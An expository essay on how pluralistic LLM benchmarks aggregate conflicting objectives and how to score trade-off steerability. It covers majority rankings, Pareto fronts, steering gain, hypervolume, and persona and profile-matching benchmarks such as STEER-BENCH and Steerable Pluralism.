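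One such pattern guarantees that majority comparisons are consistent. Rankings are *single-peaked* if you can arrange the models along a line so that, on every objective, models rank lower as you move away from the top model in either direction. The line might run from small to large models, with the fastest model at one end and the most accurate near the other.

With three models, the rankings are single-peaked if at least one model never comes last, since that model can go in the middle of the line. Formal Logic fails this test because every model comes last once.

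Duncan Black, another economist, proved in 1948 that single-peaked rankings can't produce a majority cycle if the number of voters is odd. If we mark each objective's top model on the line, the middle mark falls on some model M. More than half of the objectives have their top model at M or to its left, and on all of those M ranks above any model to its right, because M is closer to their top model. The same reasoning applies to models on the left, so M beats every other model. Removing M and repeating the process gives second place, and so on.

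Gordienko and colleagues give an example from another MMLU subject, Human Aging. An older version of GPT-4 comes second on accuracy and time and first on length, so it goes in the middle. It beats each of its rivals on two of the three objectives and therefore ranks first overall. GPT-3.5 ranks second and a newer GPT-4 ranks last.

That ranking is consistent, but few people would call it fair. The newer GPT-4 was the most accurate of the three, at 85.7% compared with 76.2% for GPT-3.5. It lost to GPT-3.5 because it took 0.09 seconds longer and its answers were 0.01 bytes longer on average. The rule ignores the size of each win, so these two small differences outweighed a 9.5-point lead in accuracy.

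The rankings were single-peaked on all 57 subjects in 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and metrics, or 40.9%. The condition held in 411 of 415 combinations when all the metrics were versions of accuracy, but in 1,015 of 3,071, or 33.1%, when the metrics included time or length. Part of the agreement came from breaking ties alphabetically on every metric, and with random tie-breaking the overall figure fell to 30.3%.

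For comparison with chance, the researchers looked at subjects one at a time:

| Models, with three metrics | Single-peaked in HELM's results | Single-peaked in random rankings |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 92.6% | 77.8% |
| 5 | 58.8% | 11.0% |
| 9 | 22.6% | 0.004% |

Real rankings are far more orderly than random ones, which supports the objection to universal domain. But a leaderboard with dozens of models and conflicting objectives can't count on its rankings being single-peaked. Majority comparisons can be consistent without this condition. Of 80 datasets from OpenML, a collection of machine-learning datasets, none was single-peaked for accuracy, training time and test time, but half gave a consistent ranking.

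### Diversity against stability

A combined ranking is also easier to change when the rankings behind it disagree. Zhang and Hardt measured a benchmark's diversity on a scale from 0, where every task ranks the models identically, to 1, where the rankings agree no more than random ones would. They then searched for changes that should not affect the overall ranking but altered it as much as possible.

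For benchmarks that average scores, the change replaced some of a task's correct labels with random ones. In principle, this keeps the models in the same order on that task but brings their scores closer together. If 80% of the labels are random, the gaps shrink to a fifth of their original size, which has the same effect on the average as cutting the task's weight to a fifth. A task with many faulty labels therefore has less influence than its stated weight suggests.

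SuperGLUE, a harder successor to GLUE, had a diversity of 0.13, and the worst irrelevant change the researchers found reversed the order of 12% of model pairs. An earlier version of the Open LLM Leaderboard had a diversity of 0.82, and the worst change found reversed 54% of pairs. The correlation between diversity and sensitivity to such changes was 0.96 for benchmarks that average scores and 0.61 for benchmarks that use win rates, where the irrelevant change was adding weaker models.

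These are worst cases, and some involved randomizing up to 99% of a task's labels. When at least half of the labels had to stay correct, the figure for the Open LLM Leaderboard fell to 13%, although at least one model still moved by 45% of the length of the table. The result is still a problem for pluralistic benchmarks, because they are meant to measure different things, and the more their objectives differ, the less anyone should rely on a single overall ranking.

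### Fitting the weights to preferences

Since the weights matter so much, some researchers estimate them from data on which models people prefer. In *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences*, Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) gave each of about 21,000 questions from the Open LLM Leaderboard its own weight. A model's score is the weighted sum of its results. Each pair in which model *i* should rank above model *j* adds log(1 + e^−(*s*ᵢ − *s*ⱼ)) to a penalty, where *s*ᵢ and *s*ⱼ are the models' scores. This term is close to zero when *i* is well ahead and grows when *j* is ahead. A program adjusts the weights to minimize the total penalty.

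In one test, the researchers fitted the weights on models with fewer than 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), then used them to rank larger models by helpfulness. The weighted scores put 77.8% of pairs in the right order, compared with 67.5% for the best single task and 54.2% for the unweighted benchmark, which is little better than chance. When the target was a different measure of helpfulness, the fitted weights gave no advantage over the best single task (62.0% versus 62.1%).

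The target rankings for helpfulness in these tests came from reward models, not human judges. The method needed about 1,000 models and 5,000 questions to work well. Some groups of about 20 models would have been enough, but the researchers had no way to identify those groups in advance. They also acknowledge that the method requires a reliable target ranking, and that anyone who has one may not need another benchmark.

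*Putting HUMANS first* (2026) describes a similar method that uses people's satisfaction ratings. It fits the weights by ridge regression, which finds the best linear prediction while penalising large weights.

Weights can predict preferences well without reflecting what people value. A geometry question may get a large weight because models that answer it correctly also tend to write pleasant replies. Developers could then raise their scores by training on geometry, without making the replies more pleasant. Neither formula requires the weights to be positive. If a question has a negative weight, a correct answer lowers the score, so a model could do better than another on every question and still rank below it. That would violate weak Pareto, the least controversial of Arrow's conditions. Fitted weights also depend on whose preferences supplied the target, and they average those preferences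 together.

### Values with no common scale

A deeper objection is that for some values the right weights don't exist. Rofin and colleagues ask whether a high score on one criterion can make up for a low score on another. A weighted mean assumes that it always can, at a fixed rate. Win rates and majority comparisons don't set a rate between points on different scales, but they still let wins on speed and length outweigh a loss on accuracy.

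Philosophers have a test for whether two options that are hard to compare are equally good. Suppose a hospital can't say whether model A, which is more accurate, is better or worse overall than model B, which protects privacy better. If the two were equally good, a slightly more accurate version of A would be better than B. But the hospital may still be unable to say whether it is. In that case, A and B were not equally good, and it seems that neither was better.

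A sceptic can answer that the hospital has an exchange rate and is just unsure what it is, because whichever model it finally buys will imply a rate, or at least a range of rates. But that choice doesn't show that a correct rate existed beforehand. The hospital might choose differently next year without having made a mistake either time. No benchmark can settle this dispute, but if there is no correct rate, a composite score records its makers' decision and can't be an estimate of overall quality.

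One partial solution is to score some failures so that success elsewhere can't offset them. AutomationBench-AA, one of the tests in the Intelligence Index, gives an agent no credit for a task if it breaks one of the task's guardrails, however much of the work it completed. But the test counts for only 5% of the index, so an agent that broke a guardrail in every task would lose at most five index points, and it could make up for that by writing better code.

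The Pareto front avoids the problem because it uses only the order of the models on each objective. Pareto comparisons never form a cycle, the comparison between two models never depends on a third, and no single objective determines the result. This is consistent with Arrow's theorem because the result isn't a complete ranking.

The number of pairs left unranked depends on the results. With *d* independent objectives and no ties, the chance that neither of two models is a Pareto improvement on the other is 1 − 2^(1 − *d*), which is 75% for three objectives and 98% for seven. All three pairs are unranked on Formal Logic, but on *StoreBench* the business and reliability scores alone are enough to rank at least 19 of the 21 pairs without weights. The Pareto front therefore answers the objection well when objectives mostly agree, but it leaves most pairs unranked when they conflict.

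People who accept some trade-offs can rank more models without agreeing on exact weights. In the earlier example of helpfulness and caution, model A led model B whenever helpfulness had a weight above 0.4, so a reader who gives helpfulness 0.5 and another who gives it 0.8 would both rank A first. A benchmark can publish that threshold and leave A and B unranked for anyone who rejects the trade-off altogether.

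## How can a benchmark reward a model for being steerable?

A benchmark that gives each model one score per objective can't credit a model for changing how it balances the objectives on request, because a steerable model has a different set of scores for each request. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, trained Llama 2, a small model from 2023, to follow instructions such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful". They asked it which animals someone could hunt for fun. It listed animals when all the weight was on helpfulness, added advice to check local laws and get a licence when the weights were equal, and refused to answer when all the weight was on harmlessness. A trade-off steerable benchmark has to turn the model's behaviour under several such instructions into a score.

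### The 2024 definition

Sorensen and colleagues start with a set F of commensurating functions, each of which stands for a balance that someone might want. F could contain "objective 1 only", "objective 2 only" and the mean of the two. For each function *f* in F, the tester requests that balance. Call the result *M*(*f*), the version of the model steered to *f*. The model is steerable to F if, for every *f* and *g* in F,

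*f*(*M*(*f*)) ≥ *f*(*M*(*g*)).

When we judge all versions of a model by one balance of objectives, the version steered to that balance should do at least as well as any other. For example, a model should be most cautious when someone asks only for caution.

This condition compares a model only with itself, so a weak model can meet it. A model that ignores every request can also meet it, because all its versions are the same and the two sides of the inequality are therefore equal.

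Requiring a strict improvement would exclude that model in principle, but noise in the measured scores can let it pass. Suppose a tester runs the same unresponsive model twice, asking for objective 1 the first time and objective 2 the second. If the errors are independent, each run has a 1/2 chance of scoring higher than the other on its requested objective, so the model will look steerable one time in four. A strict rule would also fail a good model whose best version for one request is also the best for a similar one.

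### The summed score

The roadmap's proposed score adds up how well each steered version does on its own request:

total = sum of *f*(*M*(*f*)) over every *f* in F.

Sorensen and colleagues explain that maximising this total requires both high values and a good match between versions and requests. For a single model, better matching does always raise the total. But in a comparison of two models, a difference in quality can outweigh a difference in matching. Here is a fixed model beside a steerable one, with scores on objectives 1 and 2 in brackets:

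| Request | Fixed model | Score | Steerable model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective 1 only | (0.8, 0.8) | 0.80 | (0.85, 0.2) | 0.85 |
| Objective 2 only | (0.8, 0.8) | 0.80 | (0.2, 0.85) | 0.85 |
| Mean of the two | (0.8, 0.8) | 0.80 | (0.6, 0.6) | 0.60 |
| Total | | 2.40 | | 2.30 |

The fixed model wins without responding to any request.

The roadmap offers no correction for this, but a simple one is to subtract the total that the model would get if its best single version handled every request. Call the difference the *steering gain*:

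steering gain = total − the largest total that any one version would get.

The fixed model's gain is 2.40 − 2.40 = 0. For the steerable model, the version at (0.6, 0.6) would total 1.80 by itself, and each of the others would total 0.85 + 0.2 + 0.525 = 1.575, so the steerable model's gain is 2.30 − 1.80 = 0.50.

A model that meets the 2024 definition can't have a negative gain, because each steered version does at least as well on its own request as any single version would. Misreading requests can make the gain negative. If the steerable model confused objective 1 with objective 2, its total would be 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.6 = 1.00 and its gain would be −0.80.

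The gain can fall when a model improves. Suppose the steerable model learned to reach (0.8, 0.8) when asked for the mean. Its total would rise to 2.50, but its gain would drop to 0.10, because that version alone would total 2.40. If the balanced version instead fell to (0.5, 0.5), the gain would rise to 0.625. A developer could therefore raise the gain by making the balanced version worse, so a benchmark that reports the gain should also report the total.

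### When the plain sum is right

The plain total is the better guide for someone choosing a model to deploy, provided that F reflects what users will ask for. If there are three users, one for each function, the fixed model scores 0.05 lower than the steerable model for each of the first two and 0.20 higher for the third. These users care about the result, so a model that suits them without adjustment is as useful as one that needed a request.

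Some users have a minimum standard instead. If a pharmacy can't accept a caution score below 0.85, the fixed model is useless to it. That is a reason to add a function to F that is 1 when caution is at least 0.85 and 0 otherwise, so that the plain sum counts the failure.

The gain is more useful than the total for testing a steering method. Two methods applied to different base models could have very different totals because one base model was better to begin with. Subtracting the best single version's score removes much of that difference.

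### Expected utility

A similar problem arises in multi-objective reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to earn several kinds of reward. The program may have to learn before anyone knows how its user will weigh those rewards, so it produces a set of solutions. *Quality Assessment of MORL Algorithms* (Zintgraf, Kanters and colleagues, 2015) argues for judging such sets by their value to users and proposes two measures. *Expected utility* is the average value that users with different preferences get from the set. *Maximal utility loss* is the most that any user loses by having this set instead of an optimal one.

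According to its *Performance indicators* page, the software library MORL-Baselines calculates expected utility from a list of points, several sets of weights and a utility function, which is a weighted sum by default. It finds the highest utility among the points for each set of weights, then averages these values. With the three functions in F, the steerable model gets (0.85 + 0.85 + 0.60)/3 = 0.77.

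The two measures differ when a model responds to requests incorrectly. If the steerable model mixes up its two objectives, its expected utility is still 0.77, because the calculation assumes each user gets the best point regardless of which request produced it. The summed score, divided by three, falls to 0.33. Users lose the difference, an average of 0.43, because they don't get the version they asked for. This loss is zero exactly when the model meets the 2024 definition.

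In *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, Vafa, Bentley and colleagues make the same distinction for generative models in general. They separate what a model can produce from what a user with a particular goal can get it to produce, and note that many existing metrics measure only the first.

Maximal utility loss measures the worst case, which an average can hide. If the optimal set is the best points that either model in the table reaches, the fixed model's largest loss is 0.05 and the steerable model's is 0.20. With real language models, nobody knows the optimal set, so researchers commonly train a separate model for each set of weights as a stand-in. This took Lee and colleagues 102 hours of computing on one type of GPU, compared with 9 for MAESTRO, their single steerable model. But they found that MAESTRO matched or beat the separate models, so those models were not a true upper limit,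 and losses measured against them could be too small.

### Hypervolume

*Hypervolume* scores a set of model versions without weighting the objectives. With two objectives, it is the area covered by all pairs of scores that are at least as good as a chosen reference point and that at least one version equals or beats on both objectives. With three, it is a volume.

Suppose three versions score (0.9, 0.1), (0.1, 0.9) and (0.4, 0.4), and the reference point is (0, 0). The first two each cover a rectangle of area 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. These rectangles overlap in a square of area 0.01, so together they cover 0.17. The third version covers a square of area 0.16, of which the others already cover 0.07, so it adds 0.09 and brings the total area, the hypervolume, to 0.26.

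According to Guerreiro, Fonseca and Paquete (2020) in *The Hypervolume Indicator*, the main attraction of hypervolume is that one set has a larger hypervolume than another if it contains a match or an improvement for every point in the other set and the reverse is not true. They write that only measures based on hypervolume are known to guarantee this. Changing an objective's units also has no effect on the ranking, because it multiplies every model's hypervolume by the same amount, whereas it can change a ranking based on a weighted sum. The main drawback that Guerreiro and colleagues identify is the amount of computation required, which becomes very large with many objectives.

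Choosing the reference point is also a judgment, and it can change which model ranks higher. With the reference at (0, 0), a model with only the first two versions scores 0.17 and a model with only the third scores 0.16. With the reference at (0.1, 0.1), they score 0 and 0.09.

Some testers set the reference point from the results, so the ranking of two models can depend on a third. Lee and colleagues take the lowest score on each objective across all the methods they compare and subtract a tenth of the range. Under that rule, the model whose only version is at (0.4, 0.4) leads the other by 0.144 to 0.134. Adding a very poor model at (0, 0) lowers the reference point and reverses the order, so the first model trails by 0.240 to 0.340. A benchmark can avoid this by fixing the reference point in advance.

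Hypervolume also doesn't measure whether each request reached the right point. If the versions at (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) swap labels, someone who asks for objective 1 gets 0.1 instead of 0.9, but the covered area is still 0.26. The problem also arises in practice. In *Pareto Low-Rank Adapters*, Dimitriadis, Frossard and Fleuret criticise recent methods that use one model to represent a whole Pareto front, because they map preferences inconsistently.

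### Four measures, four winners

The choice of measure can decide which method wins. Lee and colleagues compared five ways to build steerable models from Llama 2 and averaged the results over five training runs. One test asked for summaries of Reddit posts, with a reward model for summary quality and another for faithfulness to the post. The testers requested eleven balances, from all the weight on one objective to all the weight on the other, in steps of 0.1. They reported:

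- the mean weighted score, which is the roadmap's sum with linear weights, divided by the number of requests
- the score on the worst-served request
- the gap between the best-served and worst-served requests, where lower is better
- hypervolume

| Method | Mean weighted score | Worst-served request | Gap | Hypervolume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded Soups | 0.329 | −0.274 | 1.958 | 0.923 |
| Bone Soups | 0.645 | −0.184 | 2.256 | 1.470 |
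| Rewards-in-Context | 0.331 | −0.244 | 1.324 | 1.321 |
| Panacea | 0.670 | −0.618 | 3.139 | 0.790 |
| MAESTRO | 0.604 | −0.282 | 2.153 | 1.478 |

A different method wins on each measure, except that MAESTRO and Bone Soups are too close to separate on hypervolume. Panacea has the best mean but the worst result on every other measure. Adding its gap to its worst score shows that it scored about 2.5 on the request it served best. That is higher than any other method's best score, and it helped raise Panacea's mean.

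This test is unusually hard to interpret because the two reward models scored responses almost independently, which left little trade-off to steer. MAESTRO came first on all four measures in tests with BeaverTails prompts that paired helpfulness with either harmlessness or humour. The measures are most likely to rank methods differently when no method is clearly better than the rest.

Lee and colleagues warn that a small gap can mean that a model's output doesn't respond to the request, so they interpret the gap alongside the other results. For example, a fixed model at (0.8, 0.8) has a gap of zero for every set of linear weights, because every user's score is 0.8.

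### What linear weights miss

In the hypervolume example, no other version is a Pareto improvement on (0.4, 0.4), yet no linear weighting selects it. If objective 1 has weight *w*, the three versions score 0.1 + 0.8*w*, 0.9 − 0.8*w* and 0.4. The first two scores add up to 1, so one of them is always at least 0.5. A user who wants the highest possible minimum would use a max-min rule, which selects the third version because its lower objective score is 0.4, compared with 0.1 for each of the others.

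On a graph, the third point lies below the straight line between the other two, in a dent in the front. If F contains only linear weights, the benchmark gives a model no credit for reaching such a point, but hypervolume does.

Whether the point is worth reaching depends on how users value the results. A system could send each query to one of the first two versions at random and average 0.5 on both objectives, which beats 0.4. That may be fine for someone who cares only about averages over thousands of answers. But each answer would score only 0.1 on one of the objectives, and someone who asks a pharmacy's chatbot a single question gets just one answer. Roijers, Whiteson and colleagues (2015) argue on similar grounds that researchers should use what they know about the user's utility to decide which solutions they need, rather than assume they need the whole Pareto front.

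Linear weights can cause problems in training as well as scoring. *Barriers to Pareto Steerability in Preference-Conditioned LLM Alignment*, a 2026 workshop paper, identifies two obstacles for methods that train one model to respond to many balances between helpfulness and harmlessness. One is the *geometric gap*, the problem just described, where training on weighted sums can't recover the parts of the front that lie in a dent.

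The *optimisation gap* arises because updates for different objectives conflict. If one training step raises helpfulness by 1 unit and lowers harmlessness by 0.8, and the next does the reverse, each objective gains only 0.2 over the two steps. The workshop paper reports that such conflicts lead to fragmented behaviour across requests, so a small change in the requested balance need not produce a small change in the model. In its experiments, fixing only one of the two gaps was not enough.

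Researchers have proposed remedies for both gaps. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) adjusts the training steps to reduce conflicts while respecting the requested weights. *One Model, Many Goals*, another 2026 workshop paper, addresses both gaps. Its method, MERIDIAN, trains on each preference separately, then combines the resulting changes. It also replaces the weighted sum with a smoothed Tchebycheff function. The basic Tchebycheff rule picks the version whose largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point is smallest. With equal weights and an ideal of (1, 1), the largest unweighted shortfalls in our example are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6, so the rule picks (0.4, 0.4). Smoothing makes the rule easier to use in training.

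The workshop paper reports denser coverage of the front and better performance on preferences absent from training. But a benchmark with only linear weights could miss part of that improvement. If MERIDIAN adds a version that falls in a dent in the front and leaves the others unchanged, its best achievable score stays the same for every set of linear weights.

### The choice of F

Changing F can reverse the result of a comparison. In the earlier table, the fixed model beat the steerable one by 2.40 to 2.30. If we drop the mean from F, leaving the two single objectives, the steerable model wins by 1.70 to 1.60. If F contains eleven linear weightings in steps of 0.1, and the steerable model uses the best of its three versions for each one, the fixed model wins again, with an average of 0.80 to 0.71.

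With weight *w* on objective 1, the version at (0.85, 0.2) scores 0.2 + 0.65*w*, which exceeds 0.8 only when *w* is above about 0.92. The steerable model is therefore better only for people who put more than about 92% of the weight on one objective. A benchmark's total depends on how many such people its makers include in F.

*Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO* (Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) compares a single steerable model, trained with a method called MO-ODPO, with a blend of two specialist models. The blend reached the highest score on each objective, but MO-ODPO offered better trade-offs between them. A benchmark could therefore favour MO-ODPO if it included enough requests for a balance between the objectives, but it would favour the blend if it only asked for one objective at a time.

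Evenly spaced weights don't necessarily test a model's range of behaviour evenly. Of the steerable model's three versions, the balanced one is best only when *w* is between about 0.38 and 0.62, so three of the eleven weightings select it and the other eight select an extreme version. An unweighted sum over all eleven therefore depends mostly on the extreme versions.

The choice of weights affects training too. Lee and colleagues tried three ways of sampling them, and concentrating on balanced requests worked best for harmlessness and helpfulness but worst for humour and helpfulness. MAESTRO shifts its training towards the requests that the model currently handles worst. A benchmark could also search for requests that a model handles badly, but it would then measure performance in the worst case rather than for the average user.

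Testing every combination of weights quickly becomes impractical as objectives are added. In steps of 0.1, there are 11 ways to divide the weight between two objectives, 66 among three and 1,001 among five. Lee and colleagues used 13 combinations in their tests with three objectives.

If testers publish each version's score on every objective, anyone can calculate, without running the model again, how well those versions would serve a new balance. For example, with a weight of 0.95 on objective 1, the version at (0.85, 0.2) would score 0.82. This only partly replaces testing the new balance, because a request for 95% could produce a new and worse version.

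Researchers therefore need to test unseen requests directly. In *One Model for All*, He, Yang and colleagues (2026) test this separately from hypervolume and from how well a model follows the requested balance. Lee and colleagues went further by testing MAESTRO on a different pair of objectives from the one it was trained on. By changing only the instruction, they got results that covered four to five times the range the untrained base model produced with the same instructions.

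That is good evidence of transfer between objectives, but the new requests still expressed the balance as percentages. It is weak evidence of how the model would handle a request such as "give the best answer you can without falling below 0.5 on caution". Sorensen and colleagues note that F needs to contain the kinds of function that people will want in use. A model tested only on linear weights might have versions that score (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) and nothing in between. It could do well on every linear request and still give a max-min user only 0.1 on the weaker objective.

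The objectives in the functions can also be too narrow. When Lee and colleagues rescored existing answers for harmlessness and helpfulness with reward models not used in training, MAESTRO stayed ahead but Rewards-in-Context's results collapsed. They suggest that Rewards-in-Context had learned to score well on particular reward models rather than to improve the qualities those models were meant to measure. F also covers only the qualities its designers thought to include. If they left out readability, a request for caution could make every answer harder to read without lowering the score.

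A benchmark can guard against some of this by hiding part of F from developers. The hidden part would need new weights, at least one rule of a different kind, such as the minimum, and a second way of measuring each objective. Reporting results for the public and hidden parts separately would show how much of a model's steerability carries over to requests its developers had not prepared for.

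## Is imitating a profile the same as making a trade-off?

A user can steer a model by giving *weights* on the objectives and asking for the response with the highest weighted score, or by giving a *target profile*, a list of desired levels, and asking for the response closest to it. Most benchmarks that researchers have presented as steerable since the 2024 roadmap use some kind of profile or ask the model to imitate a person or community.

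The two methods can pick different responses. Suppose the target is 0.5 for helpfulness and 1.0 for caution, and there are two responses to choose from:

| Response | Helpfulness | Caution | Distance from (0.5, 1.0) | Average, weights 0.5 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.14 | 0.75 |
| Q | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

P is closer to the target, so profile matching picks P. Q is better on both objectives, so any positive weights pick Q.

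A developer might set such a target by averaging a user's past choices. If the most cautious answers available were usually only half as helpful as they could have been, a user who always chose them would get the profile (0.5, 1.0), but Q would still serve that user better.

With two responses, matching a profile is the same as comparing weighted sums, except that some of the weights can be negative. If the target is *t* and the midpoint of responses A and B is *m*, then A is closer to the target exactly when

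(*t*₁ − *m*₁)(*a*₁ − *b*₁) + (*t*₂ − *m*₂)(*a*₂ − *b*₂) > 0.

The midpoint of P and Q is (0.8, 0.95), so the weights are −0.3 on helpfulness and 0.05 on caution. Because the helpfulness weight is negative, Q's extra helpfulness lowers its score.

Profile matching makes a trade-off when both responses fall short of the target on every objective, because all the weights are then positive. With a target of (1.0, 1.0), for example, a response at (0.6, 0.6) is closer (distance 0.57) than one at (0.9, 0.3) (distance 0.71), although both average 0.6. If responses can exceed the target on some objective, however, profile matching can penalise improvement.

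### Imitating personas

Plastic Labs' *Evaluating Steerability in Large Language Models* (2024) describes what the company believed was the first trade-off steerable benchmark. The benchmark has 100 personas from five personality systems: Myers-Briggs, the Enneagram, the Big Five, the zodiac and tarot. For each persona, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote 30 statements the persona would agree with and 30 it would reject, for a total of 6,000. The tester shows a model four of a persona's statements, tells it to role-play as someone with those views, and asks whether it agrees with other statements.

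The score is a percentile rank that compares the steered version's accuracy on its own persona's statements with its accuracy on every other persona's. The average scores across personas were 80.2% for Gemini 1.5 Flash, 89.9% for GPT-4o Mini and 94.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

These percentages are not accuracy scores. Each persona has 56 statements left after the four used for steering. A version that got 31 of them right for its own persona (55%) and 28 right for every other persona (50%) would get the top rank, even though 55% is only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing.

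In practice, chance would make such a tidy result unlikely. If a version's true accuracy were 55% on its own test and 50% on the other 99, it would score higher on some of the others by luck, and its own test would rank at about the 70th percentile on average. A model that ignored the steering statements would average about 50%, because its fixed opinions would suit some personas and not others. A score of 94.6% is therefore good evidence that Claude 3.5 Sonnet responded to the statements, but it doesn't measure how often its answers were right.

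The rank also depends on how easy each persona is to predict. Here is an example with two personas:

| Version | Accuracy on X's statements | Accuracy on Y's statements |
|---|---|---|
| Steered to X | 70% | 75% |
| Steered to Y | 60% | 95% |

The version steered to each persona does better than the other versions on that persona's statements, so the model meets the 2024 condition for steerability. But the version steered to X gets a low rank because it does better on Y's statements, which are easier, than on X's.

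Plastic Labs also reported the comparison down each column, which it calls specificity. This comparison is closer to the 2024 condition. The three models, in the same order, averaged about 0.85, 0.90 and 0.92 for specificity. The company preferred to rank along the rows because similar personas lower specificity. However, similar personas can lower the row ranks too, since a version that does well on its own persona may do even better on a similar one.

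The answer key also comes from a language model. A second model, given the same persona, removed the 10–20% of GPT-4o's statements that it judged wrong. According to the resulting key, an Aquarius does not prefer face-to-face communication to online interaction. A high score on that persona shows that a model's answers match GPT-4o's idea of an Aquarius, not that they describe real people born under that sign. Plastic Labs does not endorse the five systems as science, and it left open how much expert checking the statements need. It also doubted that the test was hard enough, because language models are already good at predicting one more opinion from a few examples.

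*Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models* (Miehling, Desmond and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier persona test that measured how far a model moved from its usual behaviour. The test also used statements written by a model, but divided the shift in the requested direction by the full range between two extremes. For example, a model that endorses utilitarian statements 60% of the time by default and 80% when steered towards them has moved by 0.2 of the range. Many models moved more easily away from a trait than towards it.

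Miehling and colleagues point out that each statement in their data belongs to a single trait, so they could not study traits jointly. Such a test can't show a trade-off because it doesn't measure what a model loses on one trait when it gains on another.

### Imitating communities

*STEER-BENCH* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2025) uses real communities instead of invented personas. It covers 30 pairs of contrasting Reddit forums, such as r/Parenting and r/Childfree, across 19 subject areas. GPT-4o read sample comments from both forums with the names hidden, wrote multiple-choice questions on topics both had discussed, and picked the answer that fitted each forum. The tester usually steers a model with 12 sample answers from one forum on the same topic, then asks the question.

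The best of 13 models got about 65% of the answers right, compared with 81% for human experts. The human figure is only a rough guide to what is possible, because the validation study had just four annotators, who chose between two answers, and the researchers left out communities that an annotator didn't know.

This test is harder to pass while ignoring the request. When the two forums' answers to a question differ, a model that gives the same answer both times can be right for only one forum. A model that averages 65% across both forums must have answered at least 30% of the questions correctly for both (0.65 + 0.65 − 1).

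Most models did best when given sample answers on the topic, sometimes with the forum's name added. But Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best when given only the name, and Chen and colleagues think these two may have learned about the forums in training. Scores differed most between models on subjects such as abortion, where Qwen-2.5-32B scored 81% and Llama-3.2-3B scored 28%.

GPT-4o's answers agreed well with the annotators' pooled judgments, scoring 0.815 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. But the answers are still one model's reading of a sample of comments, and the researchers warn that the benchmark may favour models that resemble GPT-4o. The benchmark also treats each forum as having one correct view per question, which hides disagreement among its members.

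The published benchmark scores each forum separately, and none of its questions require a model to balance two forums. A tester could add one by asking for an answer that most people in both r/Parenting and r/Childfree would accept.

### Matching a list of levels

Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025) came closer to the 2024 idea in *Steerable Pluralism* by scoring each response on several attributes. They rebuilt two human-labelled datasets so that a model must choose among ready-made responses, usually two, according to a target profile.

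The Moral Integrity Corpus contains chatbot answers to moral questions from Reddit. For each answer, three crowdworkers each wrote a rule of thumb, said whether the answer agreed with it, and marked which of six morals the rule involved: care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority or sanctity. For each moral, Adams and colleagues scored a worker's response +1 if the answer agreed with a rule involving that moral, −1 if it disagreed and 0 otherwise. They added the three scores, which gives a total between −3 and 3, and rescaled it to between 0 and 1. For example, if the answer agrees with two workers' rules involving care and the third worker's rule doesn't involve care, the label for care is (2 + 3)/6 = 0.83.

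A label of 0.5 for sanctity can mean either that nobody mentioned sanctity or that one worker thought the answer upheld it and another thought the answer violated it.

The other dataset, HelpSteer2, needed little change. People had already rated its responses on five-point scales for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity.

The Moral Integrity Corpus has six morals with seven possible levels each, which gives 7⁶ = 117,649 full target profiles. HelpSteer2 has five attributes with five levels each, or 5⁵ = 3,125 profiles. For each target profile, the correct response is the one whose labels are closest to it.

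Adams and colleagues exclude ties, where every response is equally far from the target, so the number of questions varies by target. Near-ties still count in full, so on HelpSteer2 a response at a distance of 0.87 can be marked right and one at 0.90 wrong, though few users would notice the difference.

Their method shows a language model five similar examples with their labels, then asks it to score each response on each attribute. A short program picks the response whose predicted scores are closest to the target. Averaged over all targets, the method was right 55.1% to 56.2% of the time with models of 3 and 7 billion parameters, compared with about 50% for random choice.

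On a sample of 50 HelpSteer2 targets, many of which specified only some of the attributes, a 70-billion-parameter model reached 68.4% and the 3-billion-parameter model reached 59.0%. On the Moral Integrity Corpus, the larger model scored only slightly higher, at 58.9% compared with 58.1%.

In this method the program does the steering, and the model only measures the attributes. When the researchers instead described the target in words and had the 70-billion-parameter model choose, its accuracy on HelpSteer2 was 57.2%. That figure is more relevant to someone who plans to steer a chatbot by prompting it.

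Results also depend on the target profile. Models given no target did better when the correct profile was high on every attribute than when it was low on all of them, and models had difficulty matching a low profile even when told to. Adams and colleagues treat this as a bias. In HelpSteer2, however, matching the low profile means choosing an unhelpful, incorrect and incoherent response, and avoiding such a response is hardly a fault.

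Only 25 of the 3,125 HelpSteer2 targets (0.8%) set helpfulness, correctness and coherence all to the top level. The average over all targets therefore mostly reflects requests that few people would make. Reward models that pick the generally better response scored about the same as random choice on this average, although their choices might suit most users.

Low targets make more sense for some of the morals, but they don't express indifference. A weight of zero for authority means the user doesn't mind how a response treats it, while a target of zero means the response should subvert it. The user has to leave authority out of the profile to express indifference to it.

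In *VALUEFLOW*, a successor by Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026), the model writes its own responses. The paper defines steerability as expressing each requested value at a requested strength. The researchers asked ten models to favour or reject values such as benevolence and hedonism, slightly or strongly, and measured the strength of each value in the responses on a scale from −10 to 10.

When Kim and colleagues requested two similar values at once, the effects were roughly additive. When the two values were opposed, models tended to favour one at the expense of the other. For example, a request to strongly reject both conformity and hedonism often lowered one sharply and barely changed the other. With five values at once, the one the model was told to hold strongly was dominant, and those it was told to reject were mostly just weakened.

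The models could not produce the full profile, so they had to trade some values off against others. But the request did not specify which values to sacrifice, so the result shows how the models themselves balance values, not whether they would follow a user's preferred balance.

### Testing real conflicts

A trade-off benchmark needs cases where the objectives favour different responses. *Which Objectives Need a Dial?* measured how often this happens in HelpSteer, the predecessor of HelpSteer2. Excluding ties, helpfulness and correctness favoured different responses in only 2.7% of pairs, compared with 77.4% for helpfulness and brevity.

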